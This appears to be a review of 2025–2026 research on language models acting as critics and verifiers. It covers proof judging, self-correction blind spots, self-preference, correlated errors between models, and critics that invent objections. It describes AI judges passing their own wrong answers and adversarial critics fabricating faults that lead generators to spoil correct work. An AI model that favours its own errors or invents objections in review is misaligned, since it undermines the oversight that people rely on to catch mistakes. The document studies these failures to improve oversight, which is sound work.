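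| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked second among eleven models at writing undergraduate proofs, but as a critic it accepted more than 60% of the invalid ones. If half of the incoming proofs were valid, about 61% of those it accepted would be valid, compared with 75% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better because it was stricter, but it also rejected about a fifth of the valid proofs. In 94 of 95 such cases, it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as an error.

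The same trade-off appears across all eleven models. Kong and colleagues used 31 doctoral-level problems to test both writing proofs and judging them. Models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer valid ones (−0.49). Skill at proving therefore predicted a critic's strictness much better than its overall accuracy.

Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. These counts partly reflect how common each fault was among the proofs. Still, structural faults caused only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures at writing proofs, so a model can overlook a kind of mistake in others' work that it rarely makes itself.

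Critics can differ widely in strictness on the same work. In *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on intermediate results from research mathematics, GPT-5 accepted 12 of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 104. Human experts upheld between 67% and 83% of the proofs that a model judge had accepted. Smaller or cheaper models look especially risky as judges of proofs. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes an attempt to use such models, including gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers abandoned because the judges were too inaccurate or favoured certain models' work.

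Reviewing a proof one step at a time may help critics miss fewer flaws and raise fewer false objections. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that works this way and must confirm any flaw before reporting it. The checker found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones, whereas ordinary model judges missed the flaws and objected to sound work. Its three errors on valid proofs involved unstated conventions. In one, the stated condition allowed a value to be zero, but specialists assume it is positive. The result is promising, but 21 proofs are too few to show how often the checker would fail elsewhere.

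### Finding where the error is

Models are noticeably worse at locating or explaining an error than at noticing that there is one. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% at telling correct proofs from broken ones but 74% at diagnosing the flaw. The drop was 22 points for Gemini 3 and 15 for GPT-5.2. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs but gave sound reasons for only 55.1%. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) found a similar gap for images. Every model's score fell when a second model graded its explanations as well as its verdicts.

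A critic can be right that a solution contains an error but wrong about where it began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains that when a critic checks a solution step by step, the first step it rejects may only be where an earlier mistake becomes visible. Suppose the second line of a solution loses a minus sign, which leads to a negative length in the sixth. A critic may accept the second line, which looks reasonable, and reject the sixth. A reviser that changes only the sixth line leaves the sign error uncorrected.

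The earliest error in a proof may be trivial, so Kong and colleagues had their experts read each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. If a critic stops at the first error, the reviser could fix a notation mistake and leave in a later error that breaks the argument.

Critics have more trouble finding errors in longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge the individual steps of other models that use tools. On the longest quarter of runs, accuracy on individual steps fell by 4 to 13 points, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22. The judging models repeatedly failed to notice when a model retried an unsuccessful action without changing its approach.

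### What helps a critic detect more

Running the same critic several times helps only if the runs catch different errors. Kong and colleagues trained a critic and ran it eight times on each of 94 proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight runs did. Detection of invalid proofs rose from 77% to 85%, and acceptance of valid proofs fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the runs had been independent, they would have caught nearly every invalid proof and accepted only 19% of the valid ones (0.814⁸). The eight runs must therefore have mostly agreed, which limited both the benefit and the harm.

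Telling the critic what to look for can help much more. Park and colleagues' critic detected 31% of omissions when given a general instruction to find errors and 79% when the prompt listed the possible types of error, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. The list seems to have made the critic better at telling errors from correct work, but much of the further gain probably came from the critic flagging more outputs overall.

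Such a list is a simple rubric, and somebody has to write it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying criteria is checking but writing them is generation, so the problem of omissions returns when the rubric is written. It cites earlier research in which model-written rubrics were much worse than human ones, mainly because models were less good at choosing criteria than at applying them. In *CriticGen* (2026), Du, Zuo and colleagues trained a model to write a rubric for each individual answer. On 240 answers, human raters gave these rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and 4.24 for coverage, compared with 3.33 and 4.03 for a fixed checklist. The raters judged only the rubrics, so the scores don't show whether a critic using these rubrics would find more errors.

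A reliable reference can make a weak critic useful. On its own, gpt-oss-120b detected only 39% of invalid proofs. When Kong and colleagues gave it the experts' analysis of each proof and had it grade other models' reviews, it agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The two figures measure different skills, since comparing a review with an expert's notes is far easier than finding the flaw. But they suggest that a modest model is adequate when someone has already found the errors. Most pipelines produce new work that has no reference, and a critic that writes its own reference can get it wrong, as GPT-4o did on hard problems.

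For factual work, source documents supply the evidence that Singh and Pawar's Reviewer lacked. Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they note that a model with search results still has to judge which results are correct. That could be difficult when an old page and a new one disagree, since the models in their study readily accepted both answers.

Running code can settle questions that reading leaves open, if the test is right. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write programs to check solutions to 222 tasks. A good program had to accept every valid solution, however unusual, and reject every invalid one. The researchers tested the programs on 4,993 solutions that the models had not seen, some designed to fool a check.

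Unlike lenient proof critics, the programs were too strict. They rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra ranked first overall when all 19 models used the same setup, and its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of valid ones. On average, the models' programs accepted 79% of valid solutions when checking which functions a model had called, but only 40% when checking changes to code and 28% when checking the resulting state of a system.

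A high detection rate can therefore be misleading, since a program that rejects everything detects every error. Yin and colleagues examined nine of the models and found that between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a given task. In one customer-service task, the rules allowed the model doing the work to look up a customer's past disputes. GPT-6-astra's checking program omitted this look-up from its list of permitted operations, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested its program only on solutions without the look-up and had never confirmed that a complete valid solution would pass. In a separate comparison, giving GPT-6-astra more time to reason barely changed its overall score.

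Tests written by people need checking too. Yin and colleagues began with 267 tasks from established benchmarks and dropped 45 because the official checks were faulty. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

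## When the critic and the generator make the same mistakes

Kong and colleagues gained little from running their critic eight times, because the runs mostly missed the same invalid proofs. A critic can similarly share blind spots with the generator, missing an error for the same reason the generator made it. If a model has learned a wrong date, it may put that date in a report as the generator and then approve it as the critic.

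A critic can make the same mistakes as the generator for several reasons. A critic with the same weights as the generator has the same knowledge and gaps. Even a critic from another company may have learned from much of the same text. If the critic works in the same conversation as the generator, it may continue the generator's reasoning instead of checking it. Models may also rate text more highly when it resembles what they would have written.

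These causes need different remedies. A fresh session removes the conversation but keeps the same weights. A different model has different weights, but its training data may still be similar.

### How a blind spot limits review

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, calculates how many errors remain after a group of critics has reviewed a set of claims. The formula uses four quantities:

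- a, the share of claims that are wrong before review
- c, the share of those errors that no critic in the group can see
- D, the chance that at least one critic flags an error outside the blind spot
- k, the chance that a flag leads to the error's repair or removal

The share of claims still wrong after review is

a[c + (1 − c)(1 − kD)].

All errors in the blind spot survive. A visible error, meaning one outside the blind spot, survives if no critic flags it or if the repair fails. If each of m critics flags a share s of the visible errors, and the critics miss errors independently, then the share flagged by at least one critic is D = 1 − (1 − s)^m.

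Suppose that 20% of claims are wrong and that the critics cannot detect a quarter of these errors. Each critic catches 60% of the rest, and repairs succeed 80% of the time. With one critic, the formula gives 0.20 × [0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.6)] = 0.128, so 12.8% of claims stay wrong. Three critics raise D, the share of detectable errors caught, to 0.936 and lower the figure to 8.8%. Adding more critics cannot bring it below 8%, of which 5 percentage points come from errors the critics cannot detect and 3 from failed repairs.

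Gutiérrez assumes that repairs introduce no new errors, so the formula is the earlier accounting identity with damage set to zero and a detection rate of (1 − c)D. Adding damage can change which design is best. The table below uses two rates from the earlier invented example: each critic rejects 10% of correct claims, and the reviser spoils half of the correct claims that at least one critic rejects.

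| Critics | Still wrong, without damage | Correct claims rejected, as a share of all claims | Still wrong, with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 21.7% | 19.6% |

When the damage from false alarms is counted, one critic does better than three. Each extra critic catches fewer new errors than the last, while false alarms keep accumulating. The table assumes that the critics' false alarms are independent, so critics that raised the same false alarms would do less harm than it shows.

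A single critic's detection rate is not enough to measure the blind spot. In the example, one critic catches 60% of the visible three-quarters, or 45% of all errors. A critic that had no blind spot and caught 45% of errors would score the same in a test. But three critics without a blind spot would leave 6.7% of claims wrong instead of 8.8%, again assuming zero damage, and the lower limit would be 4% instead of 8%.

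Repeated runs give a rough estimate of the critic's blind spot. In Kong and colleagues' study, detection rose from 77% to 85% with eight runs. If the runs were otherwise independent, that rise would fit a blind spot of about 15% of the invalid proofs. To catch those proofs, a pipeline needs something the critic lacks, and Gutiérrez lists new evidence, tools, human expertise, independent training data and formal checks.

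### When the conversation gets in the way

A model may leave its own mistake uncorrected because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message, which the model then answered, or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, a model corrected a user who had written that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same error was in its own reply, it ended the reply without correcting it.

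Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when the error it must correct is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases when the error was the user's, and in 28% when the error was its own, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with planted errors, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that models had actually made.

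Tsui's blind spot differs from c in the formula. The models could correct these errors when they came from another source, so a critic in a fresh session should be able to detect them.

Training seems to explain much of the effect. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in eight sets of training examples. The median example had none in five ordinary sets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning examples. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were already able to make the correction.

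Tsui also compared the internal activity of two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, when an error was the user's and when it was the model's own. Shifting the activity along the average difference, towards the "user's error" state, made the models correct more of their own planted errors. A direction computed from arithmetic problems also worked on the other two sets. "Wait" barely moved the activity in that direction, so it probably works in a different way.

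Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models, even some not trained for long reasoning, often corrected them. The two results are compatible, since a model can correct many errors planted in its own reasoning and still correct more when they appear to come from a user.

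However, planted errors may be easier to correct than natural ones. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, removed the conversation, and presented the mistakes as coming from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

In an influential paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers without outside feedback and then answer again. GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 183, as described earlier, and then to 178 after a second round of review. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round. The wrong options in that test often looked relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for review pushed the model towards choosing a different option. They also showed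 that some earlier successes had depended on telling the model when its answer was right.

Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length and correct themselves as they go. Tsui found that such models had a small blind spot or even a negative one, meaning that they handled their own errors better than the user's. Across the three test sets, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of its planted errors with extended reasoning turned off and 84% with it turned on. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's perfect score on logic puzzles after a second pass, described earlier, also shows how much self-review has improved on tasks with an easy check. The 2023 figures are therefore a poor guide to how current reasoning models handle mistakes they can recognise. They provide little evidence either way about mistakes that come from missing knowledge.

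### Errors that survive a fresh session

*Verification Mirage* tests critics that share the generator's weights but not its conversation. Six small open vision models answered questions about five sets of medical images. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh session, given the image and question but not the correct answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

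A lenient critic would accept many wrong answers from any source, so this figure alone doesn't prove a shared blind spot. The researchers therefore had every model also judge every other model's wrong answers, without knowing which model had written them. This produced 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. The analysis allowed for differences in how lenient the critics were and how convincing each generator's errors were.

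All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. A critic that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own at the lowest ratio and 93% at the highest.

A further test used 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong, to check whether the models merely favoured their own work. They did favour their own correct answers, but on average their preference for their own wrong answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). The gap was 26 points for Gemma-4 but less than one for Qwen3-VL. Phi-4's preference was stronger for correct answers, though that difference could be due to chance. General favouritism probably accounts for part of the effect in some models and most of it in others.

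Hiding the proposed answer prevents it from influencing the critic, but the critic may still make the same mistake. When models solved the questions again without seeing the proposed answer, they repeated the original error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, 8.3% of the new answers were correct, 75.7% repeated the error, and 16.0% were wrong in another way or unclear. Some repetition is unsurprising because the same model received the same image and question, but this is also true of a critic that checks work by redoing it. Critics that compared the proposed answer with their own new solution accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the set of images, which was worse than asking for a verdict directly.

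The proposed remedy, MirageCheck, uses the second answer to decide what to look for. It applies only to answers that the critic has already accepted, and all steps use the same model in separate sessions:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer, which gives a rival answer.
2. A session that has both answers but no image writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
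3. A session that has the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, records what the image shows.
4. A final session receives this observation and both answers in random order, and chooses the answer that the observation supports.

The critic's approval stands only if the last step selects the original answer. Suppose a model's original answer places a shadow in the left lung and the rival answer places it in the right. The third session would report where the shadow is without being told that the side was in dispute.

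In *Verification Mirage*, MirageCheck accepted fewer wrong answers than the best alternative method, which records its visual findings before seeing the proposed answer. The reduction was 14.6 percentage points in one comparison and 19.4 in another. Average accuracy over right and wrong answers rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, where chance is 50%. On one set of images, false acceptance fell from 72% under ordinary review to 40%, but false rejection rose from 15% to 31%. The method also needed about nine model calls per answer where the researchers counted them.

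The researchers then used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision. With ordinary self-review, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, much like the decline Huang and colleagues had seen. With MirageCheck, the better critic, accuracy ended at 41.3%, which avoided the decline but was almost no improvement.

These models are small and the task is difficult. *Verification Mirage* reports that five of them accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points less often on ordinary images. The effect may differ in size for larger models or for text. Still, the experiment shows that a model's errors as critic can remain strongly linked to its errors as generator even in a fresh session.

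### Favouritism, poor judgement and excessive severity

Researchers usually call a judge's leniency towards its own work "self-preference". One proposed explanation is that judges favour familiar text. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model.

Familiarity does not seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and others' work at matched levels of perplexity. On a measure where anything above 1 indicates favouritism, judges scored 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions among the most familiar texts. Self-preference was also stronger when the judge correctly identified the work as its own, especially for programming, and it grew with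 the length of the work on both tasks.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may give its own answers high scores when they really are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing scores without an independent measure of quality can show bias where there is none. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with this by subtracting a reference score for quality from the judge's score for its own answer. It finds that writing style and the judge's later training both affect the remaining bias.

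Poor judgement can also look like favouritism. A judge that cannot answer a question is likely to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges voted on their own wrong answers with how they voted on another model's wrong answers. After this comparison, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. Those examples accounted for 89.6% of the total measured effect, so the ones that lost significance were mostly weak.

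A critic may pass a wrong answer because it favours its own work or because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the generator. The distinction matters less in a pipeline than in a ranking of models, since the wrong answer gets through either way. But it affects the remedy, because hiding who wrote the work can help only with favouritism that depends on recognising the author.

In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 looked too harsh on its own work because most of the other model judges were too generous. The models assessed one another's judgements of the risk posed by merchants, and GPT-5.1 rated its own work 0.33 points lower than the other models did. A panel of 26 human experts gave nearly the same ratings as GPT-5.1, with a difference of 0.01 points when the judges knew who had written the work and 0.09 when they did not.

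That explanation does not cover every case. Tanveer's Gemini critic rejected 35% of its own correct solutions, which had been checked against an answer key. Self-review can therefore be too lenient or too strict. A designer who assumes it is always too lenient might tell the critic to be stricter and cause more false rejections.

### Different models, similar mistakes

If a model has the same blind spots when it critiques its own output as when it generates it, a natural response is to use another company's model as the critic. This helps less when the two models make similar mistakes.

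Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. Their main measure was how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. This leaves out the questions that both got right, which would make any two accurate models look alike.

| Source of multiple-choice answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
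|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Twenty models that rated how well CVs matched job descriptions also made similar errors when compared with human ratings.

Even models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Faulty questions can also increase agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were too rare to explain the general pattern.

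Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or architecture and when they were more accurate, but the size of these effects differed between leaderboards. On HELM, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than an average pair. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added only about 5 points, less than having the same developer (6.6) or the same architecture (7.6). A different brand name also doesn't guarantee a different model. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

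They then used some of the models as judges, marking another model's answer right if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overestimated weaker models, because it accepted mistakes that it also made, and underestimated stronger ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from the judge's own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied judges that gave a verdict on a written answer. They measured the similarity of two models as

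κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A value of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 75% of questions, κ is about 0.28. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also takes account of how confident the models are.

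Nine judge models decided whether free-text answers to 8,707 questions were correct, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. Accuracy explained part of this, because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. After an adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%.

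Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models grouped by accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this pattern. If the trend continues, critics will become less independent of the models they check while errors become harder for people to find.

Both studies used models from early 2025 or before and measured similarity mainly on multiple-choice questions. Two models that choose the same wrong option might still make different mistakes in a long report or program, where there are many more ways to be wrong. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation but did not show that similarity causes the higher scores. To test that, they would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

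### What a second model adds

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared the main review arrangements on the same longer pieces of work. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors: a false fact, a contradiction, a problem in practical use, something a reader could misunderstand and an omission. Song collected 900 reviews across ten arrangements.

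The table shows seven of these arrangements. In calculating precision, a finding counts as justified only if it matched a planted error. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score that is high only if both are high.

| Critic | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
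| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, fresh session with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

The three outside models in the table received only the finished work, as Claude did in the plain fresh session. Moving Claude to a fresh session raised F1 by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Even GPT-5.4's lead over the fresh Claude session was not statistically significant. Only the repeated review in the same session differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. Precision may be understated throughout, because the scoring counted any real error that nobody had planted as a false alarm when a critic reported it.

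The arrangements differed more in which errors they found. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors. A second fresh Claude session found 8 more, for a total of 64 (42.7%). Replacing that second session with a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more, for a total of 85 (56.7%). The difference between the two pairs was 14 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

Some of this gain must come from GPT-5.4 being a better critic, since its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work for which both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, they found 76 of 145 errors, while one Claude and one GPT-5.4 review found 82. The difference is about four percentage points, with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so the experiment cannot establish that mixing models is better than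 using the outside model, GPT-5.4, twice.

The overlap between reviews suggests that the models miss partly different errors. On average, two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of their combined findings, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's fresh and same-session reviews shared 60%, so starting a fresh session did little to change which errors Claude found.

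Still, the two models were far from independent. Given their individual detection rates in the first run, independent critics would together have found about 96 errors, but these two found 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third critic raised the share of planted errors caught by at least one critic only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The best critic also depended on the material. Claude in a fresh session had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 with the original request on code (40.7% against 37.2%), but a lower one on tutorials (24.5% against 42.1%). Each figure is an average over ten pieces of work, and Song did not test the differences for significance.

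An outside model has its own knowledge gaps. Song attributed 187 of the outside critics' 1,995 false alarms to missing knowledge in the critic. In 136 of these, the critic objected that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the feature or tool was missing from its training data. Song classified the false alarms with a keyword search, and nobody checked the results by hand.

Several weaknesses limit what the 14-point gain can support:

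- The records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions with no raw output behind them, so Song could not verify them. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.
- The pairing behind the 56.7% figure was among the best available. Across runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of errors, and pairs of Claude reviews between 30.0% and 42.7%.
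- An automatic program matched findings to planted errors, and nobody audited it. It compared words with a Korean answer key, although 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. It may therefore have given Claude too little credit.
- GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was. Its findings contain no sign that it saw the answers.

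Another problem with using the experiment to study shared blind spots is that, according to the logs, Claude planted the errors itself, following instructions to insert faults. A model that deliberately writes a false statement has some idea that it is false, but it does not recognise the errors in its natural blind spots. The experiment could therefore understate how much an outside critic would help with Claude's real mistakes.

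Song ran a partial check on natural errors, using published verdicts on 649 faulty and 251 correct responses from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B. Replacing one of two self-reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the detection rate by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. With the outside critic, detection and false alarms both rose for GPT-4's responses and fell for Llama's. In that older data, changing the model may have affected how strict the review was more than which errors it could find.

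## What happens to a criticism once it is made

An error that a critic finds stays in the work until the reviser fixes it. The reviser may ignore a true criticism or respond to it with a bad change. The critic may also report an error that doesn't exist, and the reviser may spoil correct work by trying to fix it. Uptake, meaning how often the reviser acts on a criticism, therefore helps or harms depending on how many of the criticisms are true.

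Even when a single model checks and repairs its own work, many of the errors it finds can go unrepaired. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten models carried out tasks on a computer's command line and nearly always checked the result. When a check indicated an error, the error was real 93% of the time on average. But the checks exposed only 61% of wrong results, and the models repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly exposed (range 24% to 76%). Multiplying the two averages suggests that the models found and fixed about 30% of the wrong results.

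### Invented objections

Parmar and colleagues' break-even condition came from experiments at Meta on cleaning data tables. The experiments covered more than 6,000 combinations of task and condition. In the basic design, a generator proposes operations on a table. A critic instructed to find errors checks each proposal against the table and returns a verdict with reasons. The generator then responds, and the exchange runs for up to three rounds.

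Two of the tasks gave opposite results. In the first, models wrote a cleaning workflow, a list of operations such as splitting a column of full names or standardising dates. The score was the share of operations that acted on columns that existed, so a ten-step workflow with one step on a column that didn't exist would score 90%. In the second, models had to find the bad cells in 100 tables with planted errors, and the score was F1.

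| Model | Workflow score, alone | Workflow score, with critic | Error-finding F1, alone | Error-finding F1, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.1% | 85.5% | 0.191 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 66.7% | 0.078 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3 235B | 91.2% | 78.5% | 0.150 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0% | 64.5% | 0.145 | 0.219 |

The critic lowered the workflow score of all four models, by 1.6 to 15.5 points. No single model's decline was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, since each model was tested on 50 tasks, or 20 for Gemini. The evidence that the critic helped find errors was stronger, except for Gemini. Without the critic, Gemini scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because a program could not read its output. Stricter formatting instructions alone raised its score from 0.078 to 0.374, which reduced the critic's advantage to 0.014.

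Parmar and colleagues attribute Claude's large gain to the critic removing false alarms, which fits the rise in precision from 0.279 to 0.685. Recall also rose, from 0.172 to 0.441, and since removing items from a list cannot raise recall, the exchange must also have turned up bad cells that Claude had missed the first time. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, because a majority vote over five independent attempts scored 0.176, slightly worse than one attempt.

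Transcripts of 50 workflow tasks show that the harm came about because the adversarial critic invented faults and the generator rarely rejected them. The critic raised an average of 23.5 actionable points per task, and the generator accepted 95.3% of the critic's comments. Of the operations added to workflows this way, 51.9% addressed problems that the table did not have.

Claude's cleaned tables hardly changed. The share of correct cells was 89.4% without the critic and 89.9% with it, because the program that ran the workflows skipped any operation it could not carry out. The harm would be greater in a pipeline that stops at a failed step. An ordinary program could easily prevent it by comparing the columns named in a workflow with those in the table. Parmar and colleagues recommend a structural check of this kind.

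Results also varied more with the critic, which the average does not show. Claude's perfect workflows rose from 22 to 28 out of 50, but those scoring zero rose from none to two.

Critics did better where they could check each output separately. When Claude had to repair many cells, a critic raised F1 from 0.206 to 0.467, although this task also requires the model to produce new values. When Claude had to give a single overall description of a table, a critic lowered accuracy from 92% to 77%. Accuracy at filling in missing values also fell, from 76% to 64% on 50 questions. The critic's objections led Claude to change seven correct answers to wrong ones and correct one wrong answer, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

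### Asking the critic for evidence

One remedy is to instruct the generator to act only on comments that cite specific evidence in the data. When Parmar and colleagues did this, the acceptance rate fell from 95.3% to 60.3%, and the average workflow shrank from 13.3 operations to 9.4, compared with 10.3 for a model working alone. With critics that could only read the table, the best combination of instructions scored 2.7 points above a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

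The other remedy is to give the critic a way to find out whether its objection is true. A critic that could run code might count the duplicate rows in a table before complaining about them. The following workflow scores come from a different set of tasks, so the starting points differ from those above:

| Arrangement | Claude 4 Sonnet (84 tasks) | Qwen3 235B (47 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 81.4% | 90.7% |
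| Critic that only reads | 74.3% | 79.3% |
| Critic that runs code | 81.7% | 93.0% |
| Critic that runs code, generator requires evidence | 86.7% | not tested |

Claude did worse with the reading critic and gained 5.3 points with both remedies, and both changes were significant at the 5% level. Running code removed the loss, and the evidence rule produced most of the gain.

Parmar and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 benefited from the code-running critic even without the evidence rule because it accepted only about 60% of comments. Yet Qwen3 lost 11.4 points with the reading critic, more than Claude did. Its selectivity gave it little protection when the comments contained no evidence for telling good ones from bad.

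They also conclude that the critic must be separate from the generator, because Claude scored only 80.1% when it used the same code tool to check its own work. But the self-checking model had no evidence rule, so the fair comparison is with the separate critic without the rule, which scored 81.7%. The experiment shows that a separate critic, the code tool and the evidence rule worked well together, but it doesn't show how much the separation contributed.

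### Harsh and neutral critics

A critic may invent faults because its instructions are so aggressive. Parmar and colleagues tried six sets of instructions with Claude. The figures below are percentage-point changes from the score without a critic. Results marked with an asterisk come from only 20 tasks, and the others come from 100 tasks, or 200 for missing values.

| Instructions to the critic | Writing workflows | Filling in missing values | Finding bad cells |
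|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge every claim | −6.7 | −2.0 | +18.5 |
| Same, without adversarial language | −7.4 | −3.0 | +21.9* |
| Check the facts | −2.9* | −1.5 | +12.3 |
| Act as a collaborator | −2.8* | −1.5 | +27.2* |
| Work through a checklist | +1.2 | −10.5 | +12.6 |
| Minimal instructions | +1.1* | −6.5 | +22.6* |

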